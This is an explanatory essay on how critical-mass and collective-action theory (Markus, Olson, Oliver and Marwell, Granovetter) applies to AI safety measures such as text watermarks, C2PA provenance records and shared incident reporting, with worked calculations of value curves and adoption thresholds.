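# Critical mass and AI safety measures that depend on industry-wide adoption

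## Measures whose value depends on who else adopts them

*Critical mass* is the level of adoption above which an innovation keeps spreading on its own and below which its use tends to fall back. Sociologists and communication researchers developed the idea in the 1980s and 1990s to explain why some collective efforts and communication media take hold while others fail. The idea matters for AI safety because several measures that companies and governments now promote do little for a developer that adopts them alone. The clearest cases are machine-readable watermarks in AI output, signed records of where a file came from, and shared reports of incidents in which an AI system did harm or nearly did.

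Much other safety work benefits a developer regardless of what its rivals do. For example, a better internal test for dangerous behaviour lets the developer find and repair faults before release, which makes its product safer. By contrast, the first telephone was useless to its owner until other people bought telephones. An *interactive innovation* is one, like the telephone, whose value to each adopter depends on how many others have adopted it.

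The number of adopters of an innovation normally follows an S-curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off. According to *The diffusion of interactive communication innovations and the critical mass* (Mahler and Rogers, 1999), the steep rise for an interactive innovation does not begin until a critical mass has adopted it, because each potential adopter looks at how many others seem to have adopted it already. Adoption that others cannot see therefore attracts few followers.

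A fax machine is useful only if others have one too. Grant's *Sharpening the Videoconference Target* dates the invention to the 1850s, but until the 1980s most buyers bought machines in pairs to link two fixed locations. Standards from the 1960s onwards let machines from different makers exchange documents, and competition and microprocessors lowered prices. By the mid-1980s, enough businesses had a fax machine that people began asking each other whether they had one. After being asked a few times, a firm without one would look into buying a machine, which cost $1,000 to $5,000. Videoconferencing never took off in this way. Over twenty years its systems kept improving and fell in price from as much as $200,000 to under $10,000, but sales rose only steadily, which Grant attributed to a lack of critical mass. Other causes, including scarce high-speed lines and the need to schedule every call,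 also contributed, but the case suggests that making a product better and cheaper may not be enough for it to be widely adopted.

### Why interactive media reach nearly everyone or die out

Grant was applying a theory that Lynn Markus published in 1987 as *Toward a "Critical Mass" Theory of Interactive Media*. Markus adapted a sociological theory of collective action to the telephone, email, voice messaging and similar media. The theory treats universal access, where every member of a community can reach every other member through the medium, as a public good. Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves as much for everyone else and nobody can exclude people who did not help provide it. A public road comes close. Universal access fits the definition partly because latecomers enjoy it without having helped to start it.

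Markus combined this with what she called reciprocal interdependence. Early users of any innovation influence later ones, by example and by word of mouth. With an interactive medium, later users also affect earlier ones, because each person who joins makes the medium more valuable to those already using it, and each person who stays away keeps that value down. Early users can also stop using the medium if they judge that too few others have joined, which makes it less valuable to those who remain. Fulk, Flanagin and colleagues (1996) regard this as the particular weakness of such media in *Connective and Communal Public Goods in Interactive Communication Systems*.

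Suppose forty firms out of a hundred use a new messaging system. If some of the forty decide that reaching the other thirty-nine isn't worth the running cost, they leave, which makes the system less valuable to the rest, and more of them leave. If some of the sixty outsiders decide that reaching forty firms is worth the cost, they join, which gives the next firm a stronger reason to join. The number stays at forty only if no user has a reason to leave and no outsider has a reason to join. Markus concluded that use of an interactive medium is stable only when everyone in the community uses it or no one does.

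The community may be small. Grant points out that it can be a single company with many offices, or a set of manufacturers with their suppliers and vendors. A medium can therefore reach nearly everyone in one industry while hardly anyone outside that industry has heard of it.

Fulk and colleagues accept most of this but doubt that partial use must collapse, for three reasons. First, a system with several functions can survive on one of them, so a computer network that pays for itself as a shared accounting database can also carry electronic mail for a few staff at little extra cost. Second, other media can reach people who haven't adopted the new one, as the telephone did for colleagues without electronic mail. Third, a group that fails to win over its whole community can keep using the medium as a smaller community. Markus's all-or-nothing result therefore holds best for a medium with a single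 use, no substitute and users who all need to reach one another. An AI safety measure that lacks one of these features might stay partially adopted for years.

The term critical mass has a second meaning, which causes confusion in the literature. The sociologists whose theory Markus borrowed used it for the few people with the strongest interest or the most resources, who act early in a collective effort. In *Whatever Happened to Critical Mass Theory?*, a 2001 review of how others had used their work, Oliver and Marwell found that perhaps most of those who cited it took the term to mean a tipping point. They objected that this reading fits only efforts in which early contributions make later ones more worthwhile. In other efforts, the early contributors provide the good and everyone else benefits without contributing. The tipping-point meaning is the useful one for interactive innovations,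 provided that someone has first shown that the innovation is interactive.

### Free-riding, and the difference between connecting and pooling

*Free-riding* means enjoying the benefit of a measure while leaving the work of providing it to others. The economist Mancur Olson made it central to the study of groups in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He defined a collective good as one that nobody can withhold from the rest of an interested group once one member has it. Since members benefit whether or not they contribute, a rational, self-interested member does not contribute, and if all members reason this way, the group goes without the good. Olson thought the temptation grew with the size of the group, because each contribution is spread over more people and makes less visible difference. His remedy was to give private rewards to members who contribute or punish those who do not.

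Marwell tested Olson's argument with high-school students, who could pay into a fund that the experimenters doubled and then divided equally among all members, whether or not they had contributed. In a group of ten, a student who pays in one dollar gets back only twenty cents, although all ten would double their money if everyone paid in all of it. Olson's argument implies that no one would contribute. The students paid in much more than that, though less than would have been best for the group. Only one group of subjects, graduate students in economics, behaved as predicted. Companies with shareholders may behave differently from people in a laboratory, and a firm's finance department may reason more like the economists. Still, the experiments are evidence against treating free-riding as inevitable.

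Oliver and Marwell also dispute the claim that a large membership by itself makes each contribution negligible. How much a contribution matters depends on how contributions turn into benefits, and sometimes a few members can provide the good for everyone. By their reasoning, a measure that depends on a few large AI developers could face a milder collective action problem than one that depends on every website and app.

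Whether a firm can free-ride depends on what the members share. Fulk and colleagues separate *connectivity*, the ability of members to reach one another directly, from *communality*, a common store of information that all of them can use. The telephone network provides connectivity, and an industry's pooled statistics provide communality.

Connectivity has a physical part and a social part. A few rich members can pay for the wires and machines, and the rest then free-ride on them. The social part consists of people answering each other's calls, so nobody can supply it on someone else's behalf. Nobody can free-ride on it either, because anyone who uses the network adds to it and anyone who withdraws loses the benefit. Fulk and colleagues cite a homeless man who reached a city's electronic network through a public library terminal. He had paid nothing for the system, but his messages to officials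 made it more useful.

The incentives are reversed in a pool of information. A contributor already has the information it puts in, so it can gain only from what others contribute, which it can usually read without contributing anything itself. Fulk and colleagues use the example of police forces that share intelligence on drug trafficking. An agency may use what other agencies' informants have supplied but withhold its own reports for fear of exposing its informants. Shutting that agency out would be risky, because an uninformed force can blunder into another's operation, so the other members may do better to tolerate it. A few members can build a useful pool by themselves if they hold most of the information, but no subset can do so if every member holds a piece that nobody else has.

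Thorn and Connolly studied such a pool experimentally. Each player managed one country's farm output, knew the demand there for every product, and could pay to enter that knowledge in a database open to all. Players contributed less when contributing cost more and when the information was worth more to some players than to others. They contributed more when they could bid to compensate one another. The effect of group size is less clear. Oliver and Marwell report that it made no difference in Thorn and Connolly's 1987 study, while Fulk and colleagues cite a 1990 publication by Thorn and Connolly as showing the predicted advantage of small groups. Oliver and Marwell also point out that the payoffs made withholding the best choice for each player whatever the others did, so the experiment cannot show what happens in a pool that becomes more useful as more people contribute.

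### What German banks did

Mahler and Rogers looked for critical mass in the adoption of 12 telecommunications services by 392 German banks. They found that the most important obstacle to adopting a new service was that too few others had it. The obstacles were the same for the most innovative banks as for the rest. This matters to advocates of a new measure because it suggests that even the firms that usually go first are deterred when few others have adopted it.

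Mahler's (1996) *Determinanten der Diffusion neuer Telekommunikationsdienste*, an earlier report on almost 400 German banks, gives more background and reaches more cautious conclusions. Larger banks, and banks that already had related equipment and know-how, adopted more. Growing banks and banks with a general record of innovation did not. Complexity and a poor fit with the bank's organisation also hindered adoption. The survey did not generally confirm the theoretical explanation for why new telecommunications services tend to start slowly.

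Mahler and Rogers concluded that researchers should determine the strength of network effects for each new service rather than assume they always exist. Mahler had already recommended a separate diffusion study for each one. The evidence comes from one industry in one country in the 1990s, and a bank that cites low diffusion as its reason for waiting may have other reasons. Even so, the warning applies to AI safety, where an argument that a measure "only works if everyone does it" needs evidence about that measure in particular.

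### How the three measures work

A *watermark* is a machine-readable signal placed in the content itself. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains the version in the company's Claude models, which builds on a method Google DeepMind published in 2024. A language model writes one word at a time, choosing each from a list of plausible candidates. After "The weather today was cold and", for example, it could choose "overcast" or "grey". A random number ordinarily determines the choice, but when the watermark is on, a secret key and the preceding few words determine it instead. Readers notice no difference, but someone with the key can check whether a passage follows the choices the key would have produced and estimate the probability that the model was involved. Longer passages allow more confident estimates. The signal is weaker in code and plain statements of fact, which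 allow less freedom of wording, and a complete rewrite removes it.

Each developer has its own key and possibly its own method, so a test for Claude's watermark cannot detect text from another company's model, and a negative result does not show that a person wrote the text. An editor with an article of unknown origin would need a check for every model the writer might have used, and those checks would still miss text from models that leave no mark. A text watermark therefore depends on other firms marking their own text and providing detectors that outsiders can use. Anthropic restricts its text detector for now to eligible organisations, such as regulators, news media and researchers, and to selected business customers, according to *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. The EU's AI Act prompted the launches of 2026. Anthropic marks text worldwide, while Southern (2026), in *OpenAI To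 Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*, reports that OpenAI's watermark applies in the EU. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations.

A *provenance record* is signed metadata attached to a file that describes how the file was made and edited. The main standard is Content Credentials, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A camera, editing program or AI image generator that follows the standard records the file's origin, its edits and whether AI was involved. It adds a hash, a short code computed from the file that no longer matches if the file is altered, then signs the record with a private cryptographic key and embeds it in the file. An application that can read the record uses the matching public key to check that neither the file nor the record has been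 altered since, checks whether the signer is on a list of trusted signers, and shows the viewer a badge. The check establishes who vouches for the file's history, but not that the picture is true.

An adopter depends less on its rivals than on the other firms that handle the file. A camera maker can attach a signed record to every photograph, but the record helps a viewer only if the editing program updates it, the platform keeps it and the viewer's application displays it. Converting, re-saving or taking a screenshot of a file can remove the record. C2PA partly addresses this by adding a watermark or a stored fingerprint that lets an application find the lost record online. According to the coalition's own explainer, effectiveness depends on widespread adoption and user awareness. A single adopter may still benefit, since people who know a news publisher can confirm that a clip came from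 that publisher. But they can conclude little from a missing record, because most genuine files may lack one too.

An *incident-reporting scheme* collects accounts of what went wrong. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts both harmful events and near misses as incidents. A company, an employee, a user or a victim sends a report to a receiving body, which may pass on the lessons, publish the facts, order an audit or take regulatory action. Wei and Heim found that few schemes serve both learning and accountability, since firms that expect a fine are reluctant to report their mistakes. Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) sets out a draft scheme aimed at learning. Firms would report AI security incidents and near misses in confidence, and the scheme would notify affected organisations, look for safeguards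 that fail repeatedly and turn the findings into guidance. At present, according to the proposal, firms often investigate incidents alone and don't share what they learn.

The scheme depends on reports from other firms, so it is a communal good in Fulk and colleagues' sense, and firms have weak incentives to contribute. Where no law requires a report, a developer that describes its own near miss learns nothing new and risks its reputation. Wei and Heim add that wide coverage matters most when information is scattered among many parties, as it may be with AI. One study they cite estimated that the US aviation regulator's systems captured 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft, using reports from one central system and at least ten others. AI is well short of that coverage. In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) complain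 that a flaw common to every company's models is typically reported to only one company. Their tool is meant to send one report to everyone concerned. Trust in the body that receives reports also affects who joins. In CircleID's *SAFE for Whom?*, a pilot attributes the success of the American aviation scheme to its intermediary, NASA, which neither regulates the airlines nor competes with them.

### What an assessor has to find out

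Anyone who wants an industry to adopt such a measure, or who must judge whether it will, has six questions to answer. They are in a practical order because each answer narrows the next question.

1. What is partial adoption worth? The answer is a value curve, which shows how the total benefit changes as adoption rises. It also settles whether the measure is interactive at all, the point that Mahler and Rogers refused to take for granted.
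2. How many adopters are enough? Each firm has a threshold, the level of adoption by others at which it will adopt too, and the spread of those thresholds determines where critical mass lies.
3. Who gains by holding out? Some firms merely wait for company, and a larger number of adopters will bring them in. A firm that profits from being the exception may have more reason to stay out as others join.
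4. Who should move first? First movers bear the cost before critical mass exists, and some of them draw many more followers than others.
5. Which lever fits? An advocate can offer side benefits that do not depend on anyone else, propose a contract that binds each party only if enough others sign, or press for a legal duty.
6. How much coverage has adoption really produced? A company can announce a measure and leave it switched off in half its products, and a platform can delete a mark that the developer did apply.

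## Working out what partial adoption is worth

An assessor can draw a measure's value curve, which the research literature calls its production function, for a particular user and purpose, such as a picture editor deciding whether to print a reader's photograph. The assessor estimates how much the measure would help that user if a tenth of firms had adopted it, then half, then nearly all. The curve's height at the present level of adoption is what partial adoption is worth today. Its slope at that point is how much value the next adopter would add, which influences whether adoption continues more than the height does.

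In *A Theory of the Critical Mass*, Oliver, Marwell and Teixeira (1985) worked out how the slope affects people's willingness to contribute. In their main example, a neighbourhood of 1,000 homes is about to lose its school, which would cut the value of each home by $20,000. Spending $100,000 on a lawyer would certainly save the school, and a smaller sum would give a smaller chance. Let V be the value of the school to one homeowner, k the cost of contributing one unit, and P(r) the chance of success once the fund holds r units. A homeowner who paid the whole sum would have a net payoff of V × P(r) − k × r. Contributing another unit is worthwhile only while the slope of P is greater than k/V.

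In this example, a homeowner's $100 must raise the chance of success by more than half a percentage point to be worth paying. If it raises the chance by a full point, the homeowner gets back an expected $200. If each $100 adds only a tenth of a point, the homeowner gets back an expected $20 and has no reason to pay, although each contribution is worth $20,000 to the neighbourhood as a whole.

### The shapes a value curve can take

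On a *decelerating* curve, each contribution adds less than the one before. Oliver and colleagues use the example of residents who telephone city hall about a pothole in a middle-class district. The first call makes the chance of a repair 0.4, and the next five raise it in turn to 0.7, 0.8, 0.85, 0.88 and 0.90. Someone usually makes the early calls because each one raises the chance so much. After that, another call adds little, so the other residents leave it to someone else, and the group gets most of the benefit but rarely all of it.

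On an *accelerating* curve, each contribution adds more than the one before. In a poor district with little political influence, the first twenty calls bring the chance of a repair to 0.01 and the next twenty bring it to 0.1, but another twenty worry officials enough to raise it to 0.9. No single early caller has a good reason to call, so Oliver and colleagues expect "a lot of nothing going on" in a group of people with similar interests and small resources. If the early calls are made anyway, each one makes the next more worthwhile and participation snowballs. They think goods with accelerating curves are the best candidates for contracts that bind the whole group.

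A corporation that owned all 1,000 homes would behave differently. It would pay the full $100,000 on an accelerating curve, since the last dollars do the most good. On a decelerating curve it might spend $15,000 and accept that success was likely but not guaranteed. The accelerating curve is therefore a problem mainly for groups whose members each control a small part of the total.

Economists more often assume an S-shaped curve, which accelerates at first and then decelerates as the benefit approaches its maximum. It presents much the same problem as a decelerating curve if its flat start is short, and as an accelerating curve if its flat start is long. A step stays flat until there are enough contributors and then jumps, as when one more vote turns a minority into a majority. On a straight line, every contribution adds the same amount, so a person's decision does not depend on what anyone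 else has done.

The economist Jack Hirshleifer described a more demanding case in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983). On a low-lying island, each landowner builds a dike along one stretch of the coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dike, so the height of that dike determines how well the whole island is protected. Hirshleifer called this kind of protection a *weakest-link good*. If each firm can only adopt a measure or not, the value curve of a weakest-link good is zero until the last firm joins.

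The incentives to contribute are better than this shape suggests. Once all the others have built their dikes, the last landowner decides whether the island floods, and cannot free-ride because a low dike would flood their own land too. Hirshleifer therefore expected free-riding to do less damage to weakest-link goods than to ordinary public goods. But this reasoning depends on every landowner wanting to stay dry. A firm that profits from being the exception has no such reason to adopt a safety measure, and by holding out it can deny the benefit to everyone else.

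All these predictions depend on simplifications. Oliver and colleagues assume that people decide one after another and know both the curve and what others have already contributed. AI developers rarely know either, so an assessor who estimates and publishes the curve may change what they decide.

### What a missing mark tells a reader

Marks on AI output, whether watermarks or signed provenance records, have two uses with different value curves. The first is to confirm that a marked item is AI-made. Leaving false alarms aside, a teacher who finds OpenAI's watermark in an essay knows that an OpenAI model produced some of the text, even if no other developer marks anything. The number of AI-made items a checker can identify rises in proportion to the number that carry marks, so the value curve is a straight line. For this use, a watermark is hardly an interactive innovation.

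The other use of marks is to decide whether an unmarked item is human-made. The value of each developer's marks for this purpose depends on how many other developers mark their output.

A short calculation gives the shape of this curve. Let p be the share of all items that are AI-made. Let q be the *readable share*, the share of AI-made items that carry a mark which a checker can in fact find and read. If there are no false alarms, the unmarked items consist of all the human-made ones, a share 1 − p of the total, and the AI-made ones without a readable mark, a share p(1 − q). The chance that an unmarked item is AI-made is therefore

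p(1 − q) / (1 − pq).

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 photographs, 500 are AI-made and 300 of those carry a readable mark. Of the 700 without a readable mark, 200 (29%) are AI-made. The table shows how this percentage changes when a different share of AI-made items carries a readable mark, and when AI-made items are rarer or more common.

| Readable share (q) | 10% of items AI-made | 50% of items AI-made | 90% of items AI-made |
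|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 7% | 41% | 86% |
| 0.6 | 4% | 29% | 78% |
| 0.9 | 1% | 9% | 47% |
| 0.99 | 0.1% | 1% | 8% |

The chance that an item without a readable mark is AI-made falls as the share of AI-made items with readable marks rises. If a tenth of all items are AI-made, each additional percentage point of that share lowers the chance by about the same amount. If half are AI-made, the last percentage point lowers it about four times as much as the first. If nine-tenths are AI-made, the last point lowers it about a hundred times as much as the first, and the chance is still close to 50% when 90% of AI-made items have readable marks.

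The same measure can therefore be worth a good deal in one setting and almost nothing in another. An editor might print an unmarked photograph only if the chance that it is AI-made is below 5%. That requires a readable share of about 53% if a tenth of the photographs on offer are AI-made, 95% if half are, and 99.4% if nine-tenths are. For this editor the curve is close to a step, because marks are of little use until the chance falls below 5%. As AI-made content becomes more common, the step moves to a higher readable share, and a share that was once high enough becomes too low.

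The shape of the curve also depends on what the assessor puts on the horizontal axis. Suppose that half of all items are AI-made, that five developers produce 50%, 25%, 15%, 7% and 3% of the AI-made items, and that every mark is readable. If the developers adopt in that order, the chance that an unmarked item is AI-made falls from 50% to 33%, 20%, 9%, 3% and finally zero. Each new adopter reduces the chance by less than the one before, because the first few account for most of the output. If the smallest developer adopts first and the largest last, the chance is still 33% after four of the five have joined. The number of signatories is therefore a poor guide to a measure's value without their shares of the output.

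### When deceivers choose their tools

The calculation assumes that unmarked AI items are a random selection of all AI items. But people who want to pass off AI work as their own have a reason to choose tools that leave no mark. Willison (2024), a software developer, argued that watermarking might make sense if ChatGPT were the only language model, but that determined cheats could switch to one of several capable models without watermarks.

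Take 1,000 items again, of which 500 are human-made, 400 come from people who use AI openly, and 100 come from people who use it to deceive. As long as one adequate tool leaves no mark, all 100 deceptive items can come from it. If every other developer marks its output and open users stay with those developers, the 400 open items carry marks and 600 items do not. The chance that an unmarked item is AI-made falls from 50% to 17%, but the chance that it is deceptive AI work rises from 10% to 17%, because the marks have removed only harmless AI items from the unmarked group. The chance of deception drops to zero only when every adequate tool marks its output.

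Against determined deceivers, marking is a weakest-link good, so it provides little protection until every tool good enough for their purpose adopts it. A weak model that writes clumsy essays does little harm by staying unmarked, but a strong model with published weights could defeat everyone else's efforts, because anyone can run it without the developer's watermark.

Even universal adoption produces the step only if marks are hard to remove. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the kind of scheme that Anthropic now uses. In *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, he lists several easy ways to remove such a mark, including translating the text into French and back or having an open model paraphrase it. He also notes that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz still expects watermarking to do more good than harm in practice.

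One reason for that view is that many deceivers make little effort. Li Xiang, first author on OpenAI's technical paper about its text watermark, made this point in an interview with 樊晓丽 (Fan Xiaoli, 2026) for *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, an article in a Chinese science newspaper. Li expects the watermark to work mainly against people who copy and paste AI text unchanged, and to do little against careful rewriting. A realistic value curve adds the two groups together. It rises gradually as marks catch careless deceivers, but the part that depends on determined ones stays near zero until they have no good unmarked tool and no easy way to remove the marks. An assessor therefore needs to know which group causes the harm in question, and should use separate curves for students who paste in essays and for a state-backed propaganda office.

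### Why the readable share stays below the adoption rate

A detector misses some of the marks that developers apply, so the share of output with a readable mark is smaller than the share that comes from adopters. In October 2026 OpenAI published tests of its text watermark, textGrain. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the detector, when set to wrongly flag about 1% of unmarked passages, found the watermark in about 80% of psychology passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and about 95% of those of 400 tokens (roughly 300 words). The detection rate was substantially lower for mathematics.

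Editing passages reduced detection more than their being short did. Fan reports that in a test on 400-token passages, the detector found 92% of unedited passages, 66% of those with 10% of their words replaced by synonyms, and 17% of those with 25% replaced.

These rates limit what even full adoption can achieve. Suppose that half of all passages are AI-made and every developer uses a watermark that performs as textGrain did on psychology. An unmarked passage of 200 tokens would have a 17% chance of being AI-made, and one of 400 tokens a 5% chance. If writers routinely changed a quarter of the words, the chance would be 45%, only slightly below the 50% chance without watermarks.

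The share of AI text that a detector can identify is the adopters' share of that text multiplied by the detection rate. If adopters produce 80% of AI text and the detector finds 80% of their marks, it identifies 64% of AI text. If half of all passages are AI-made, a passage with no detected mark then has a 26% chance of being AI-made, compared with 17% if detection were perfect. Images and audio have similar gaps. OpenAI warns on a help page that its checking tool may find no signal because an item predates the company's marks, came from an unsupported product, or lost its marks through editing or sharing. Older files affect the value curve because people will keep seeing them for years after every developer has adopted marking.

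Better methods can raise the limit. The French developer Mistral published a new text watermark and detector on 2 December 2026. According to Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, the detector finds 91–95% of watermarked outputs of 256 tokens at a false-positive target of 0.1%, and outperforms textGrain and other methods in comparable tests. The figures are for unedited outputs, so they do not measure how well the mark would survive deliberate rewriting.

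The lower false-positive target may matter as much as the higher detection rate, particularly when few developers have adopted marking. If 100 of 1,000 essays are AI-made and only 5% of those carry a readable mark, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate would correctly flag five essays and wrongly flag about nine human-written ones. If 80% of the AI-made essays carried a readable mark, it would correctly flag 80 and still wrongly flag about nine. So the claim that a mark identifies AI work at any level of coverage holds only if false positives are rare compared with marked items. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the detector would wrongly flag about one human-written essay.

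Separate detectors for each developer make this worse. A checker who ran ten of them, each with a 1% false-positive rate and independent errors, would wrongly flag nearly one in ten human-written texts. Wider adoption therefore has a drawback as well as a benefit, unless developers agree on a shared detector or accept much stricter false-positive targets.

Some of the benefit is available without any marks. The research group Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of commercial detectors that look for signs of AI writing in the text itself. When models imitated a particular author's style, two of the detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, missed about 10% and 11% of the AI passages. If false alarms are again ignored, a detector that misses 10% of AI passages is as useful as a watermark with a readable share of 90%. If half of all passages are AI-made, an unflagged passage would then have a 9% chance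 of being AI-made. Adding watermarks with a readable share of 60% would lower that chance to about 4%. Without the detector, the same watermarks would lower it from 50% to 29%, a much larger gain.

Such detectors also work on text from developers that refuse to add marks, which weakens the case that marking is worthless unless every developer does it. But Epoch AI tested only one way of evading the detectors, and their makers can change them without notice. An assessor should draw the value curve assuming the best available alternative is already in use, and count only what marks add to it.

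### Whether partial marking can do harm

So far the curves start at zero and never fall below it, but they could if readers place too much trust in items without a mark. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) studied this problem with warnings on false news headlines. Fact-checkers can examine only a fraction of what appears online, so a headline without a warning may be one they found true or one they never checked.

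In their mathematical model, a reader starts with some belief that a headline is true and some idea of how often fact-checkers check headlines and make mistakes. A reader who reasons correctly from this will believe a headline less if it carries a warning and more if it does not. This is the same reasoning as in the calculation for unmarked items, with "false" in place of "AI-made". It is sound on average, but it also raises belief in the false headlines that the fact-checkers missed.

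The first experiment involved 5,271 Americans recruited in 2017 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each saw 12 true and 12 false headlines. For one group, six of the false headlines carried the words "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers"; the control group saw no warnings. Participants rated each headline's accuracy on a four-point scale, which the researchers converted to run from 0 (not at all accurate) to 1 (very accurate). In the group that saw warnings, false headlines averaged 0.187 with a warning and 0.229 without one, compared with 0.220 in the control group. True headlines averaged 0.542 in the group that saw warnings and 0.530 in the control group. These effects are small, but 21.5% of the participants the researchers asked about it thought that headlines without a warning had been checked and verified.

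The second experiment put a bolder warning, the word "FALSE" stamped across the picture, on 12 of the 16 false headlines. The 1,568 participants, all social media users, said whether they would consider sharing each headline. Those who saw the warnings would consider sharing 16.1% of the stamped headlines, compared with 29.8% of false headlines in the control group. But they would consider sharing 36.2% of the false headlines without a stamp, even though the instructions explained that headlines without a stamp might not have been checked.

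In the second experiment, the warnings did no harm overall, since the share of all 16 false headlines that people would consider sharing fell on average from 29.8% to about 21%. But if fewer than about 32% of the false headlines had carried a stamp, and both effects had stayed the same size, the harm would have outweighed the benefit. In the first experiment, the break-even point would be about 21%. These figures are rough, because readers who know that checks are rare should draw weaker conclusions from a missing warning, but they show how a value curve could begin below zero.

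Pennycook and colleagues also tested a remedy. A third group in the second experiment saw "TRUE" stamped on 12 of the 16 true headlines as well as "FALSE" on 12 of the false ones. This made it clear that headlines with no stamp had not been checked, and the group was slightly less willing to share them than the control group was. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to mark AI output and also attach signed records to genuine photographs, so that a picture with neither would count as unknown.

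Unlike a fact-checker's warning, an AI label describes how an item was made, not whether it is true. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) tested such labels on 1,354 people in the EU and the United States. Each judged 24 social media posts that combined a true or false claim with a human-made or AI-generated image. One group saw no labels, another saw a label on every AI-generated image, and a third saw labels with deliberate errors.

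Compared with the group that saw no labels, the two groups that saw labels were better at rejecting false claims illustrated with AI images, but worse at accepting true claims illustrated with them. They were also more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images, which mostly carried no label. Their judgements of true claims with human-made images did not change. Overall, labels made participants slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. Höltervennhoff and colleagues conclude that people took the label as a sign that a claim was false.

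This harm differs from the one that incomplete fact-checking causes, and wider adoption would not necessarily prevent it. In the group with correct labels, every AI image was already labelled. A reader who takes "not AI" to mean "true" will believe an old photograph with a false caption however many developers mark their output. Changing the label's wording may help. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a review of research on AI labels, cites work by Wittenberg and colleagues that compared labels saying how content was made with labels warning that it might mislead. Both kinds reduced belief in misleading posts, but labels that said only that AI was used had little effect on whether people intended to engage with those posts.

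Other experiments found weaker effects or none, though most measured only the labelled item. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about public policies. The researchers told some participants that an AI had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no author. The attribution did not significantly change how persuasive the messages were. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) used a representative sample of British adults and found that an AI label made an article seem less accurate but had limited other effects. It also lists earlier studies that found no significant effect on credibility or quality, and suggests that their use of volunteer samples may partly explain the mixed results.

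There is also some evidence that mixing AI and human work itself makes people suspicious. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) summarises an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, who showed people identical human-written Airbnb profiles and attributed them either to a person or to an AI. The AI attribution lowered trust only when participants believed they were seeing a mixture of both. Partial marking tells readers that they are seeing such a mixture, so it could make them warier of marked items while making them trust the rest more.

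Nobody has yet run the most useful experiment, which would vary the share of AI items that carry a label and measure belief in the unlabelled ones at each level. The third group in the study by Höltervennhoff and colleagues comes closest, since a third of its AI images had no label. But a third of its human-made images carried a false label, so the result cannot isolate the effect of missing labels. Without that experiment, the left-hand end of the curve is uncertain for any measure that shows labels to the public. The risk that labels mislead readers is smaller for text watermarks while only approved researchers and organisations can use the detectors, because ordinary readers then see no labels.

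## Estimating how many adopters are enough

A value curve shows what each level of adoption is worth, but whether an industry reaches a given level depends on its firms' thresholds. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) showed that the outcome can depend heavily on a single threshold. He imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

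Granovetter then changed one person's threshold from 1 to 2. Someone still breaks the window, but nobody now has a threshold of 1, so the riot ends with one rioter. The two crowds are almost identical, yet newspapers would describe one as a crowd of radicals and the other as solid citizens with one troublemaker among them. Granovetter concluded that inferring what individuals want from what the group does is hazardous. By the same reasoning, when only one company has adopted a safety measure, several others may be nearly ready to follow.

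### Where adoption begins to sustain itself

To locate critical mass, an assessor can plot the share of firms that would adopt against the share they expect to adopt. Suppose that a survey of equal-sized firms produced these answers:

| Share of firms expected to adopt | Share that would then adopt |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 20% | 12% |
| 40% | 40% |
| 60% | 75% |
| 80% | 85% |
| 100% | 90% |

If straight lines join these points, the two shares are equal at about 8%, 40% and 87%. Adoption can rest at any of these levels, because the firms' expectations turn out to be correct, but 40% is unstable. If firms expect 30% to adopt, only 26% do. Once they expect 26%, only 20% do, and adoption falls towards 8%. If they expect 50%, about 58% adopt, then 71%, then 80%, and adoption rises towards 87%. The critical mass is therefore 40%, the point on a graph where the curve of would-be adopters crosses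 the diagonal from below.

Adoption can fall back to 8% only if firms can drop the measure. In Granovetter's simplest model nobody leaves, so participation that starts at zero rises until the two shares are first equal, then stops.

The average threshold is a poor guide to that level. Granovetter modeled a crowd of 100 people whose thresholds for joining a riot followed a bell curve with an average of 25. When the thresholds were close together, too few people had low ones for the riot to spread, and at most about six people joined. When the standard deviation, a measure of spread, passed about 12.2, the number of rioters jumped to nearly 100, with the average unchanged. So an advocate who knows that developers would, on average, adopt a safety measure once a quarter of the industry had done so still needs to know how much their thresholds vary.

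A bell curve may also be the wrong shape. Oliver and Marwell describe work by C. C. Yin on populations with two camps, one much readier to protest than the other. Such populations do not show the sudden jumps that a single bell curve can produce. If AI developers fall into two camps, such as those that sell to cautious businesses and those that release model weights for anyone to use, adoption might spread through one camp without reaching the other.

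### An industry of five developers

AI developers differ greatly in size, so it makes more sense to express their thresholds as shares of the industry's output than as numbers of firms. In a hypothetical industry of five developers, each will watermark its output once a certain share of all output is watermarked.

| Developer | Share of output | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A | 35% | 40% |
| B | 25% | 30% |
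| C | 20% | 20% |
| D | 15% | 5% |
| E | 5% | 0% |

E adopts without waiting for anyone, which brings coverage to 5% of output. That is enough for D, whose adoption raises coverage to 20%. C then adopts and raises it to 40%. That is enough for A and B, so all five adopt.

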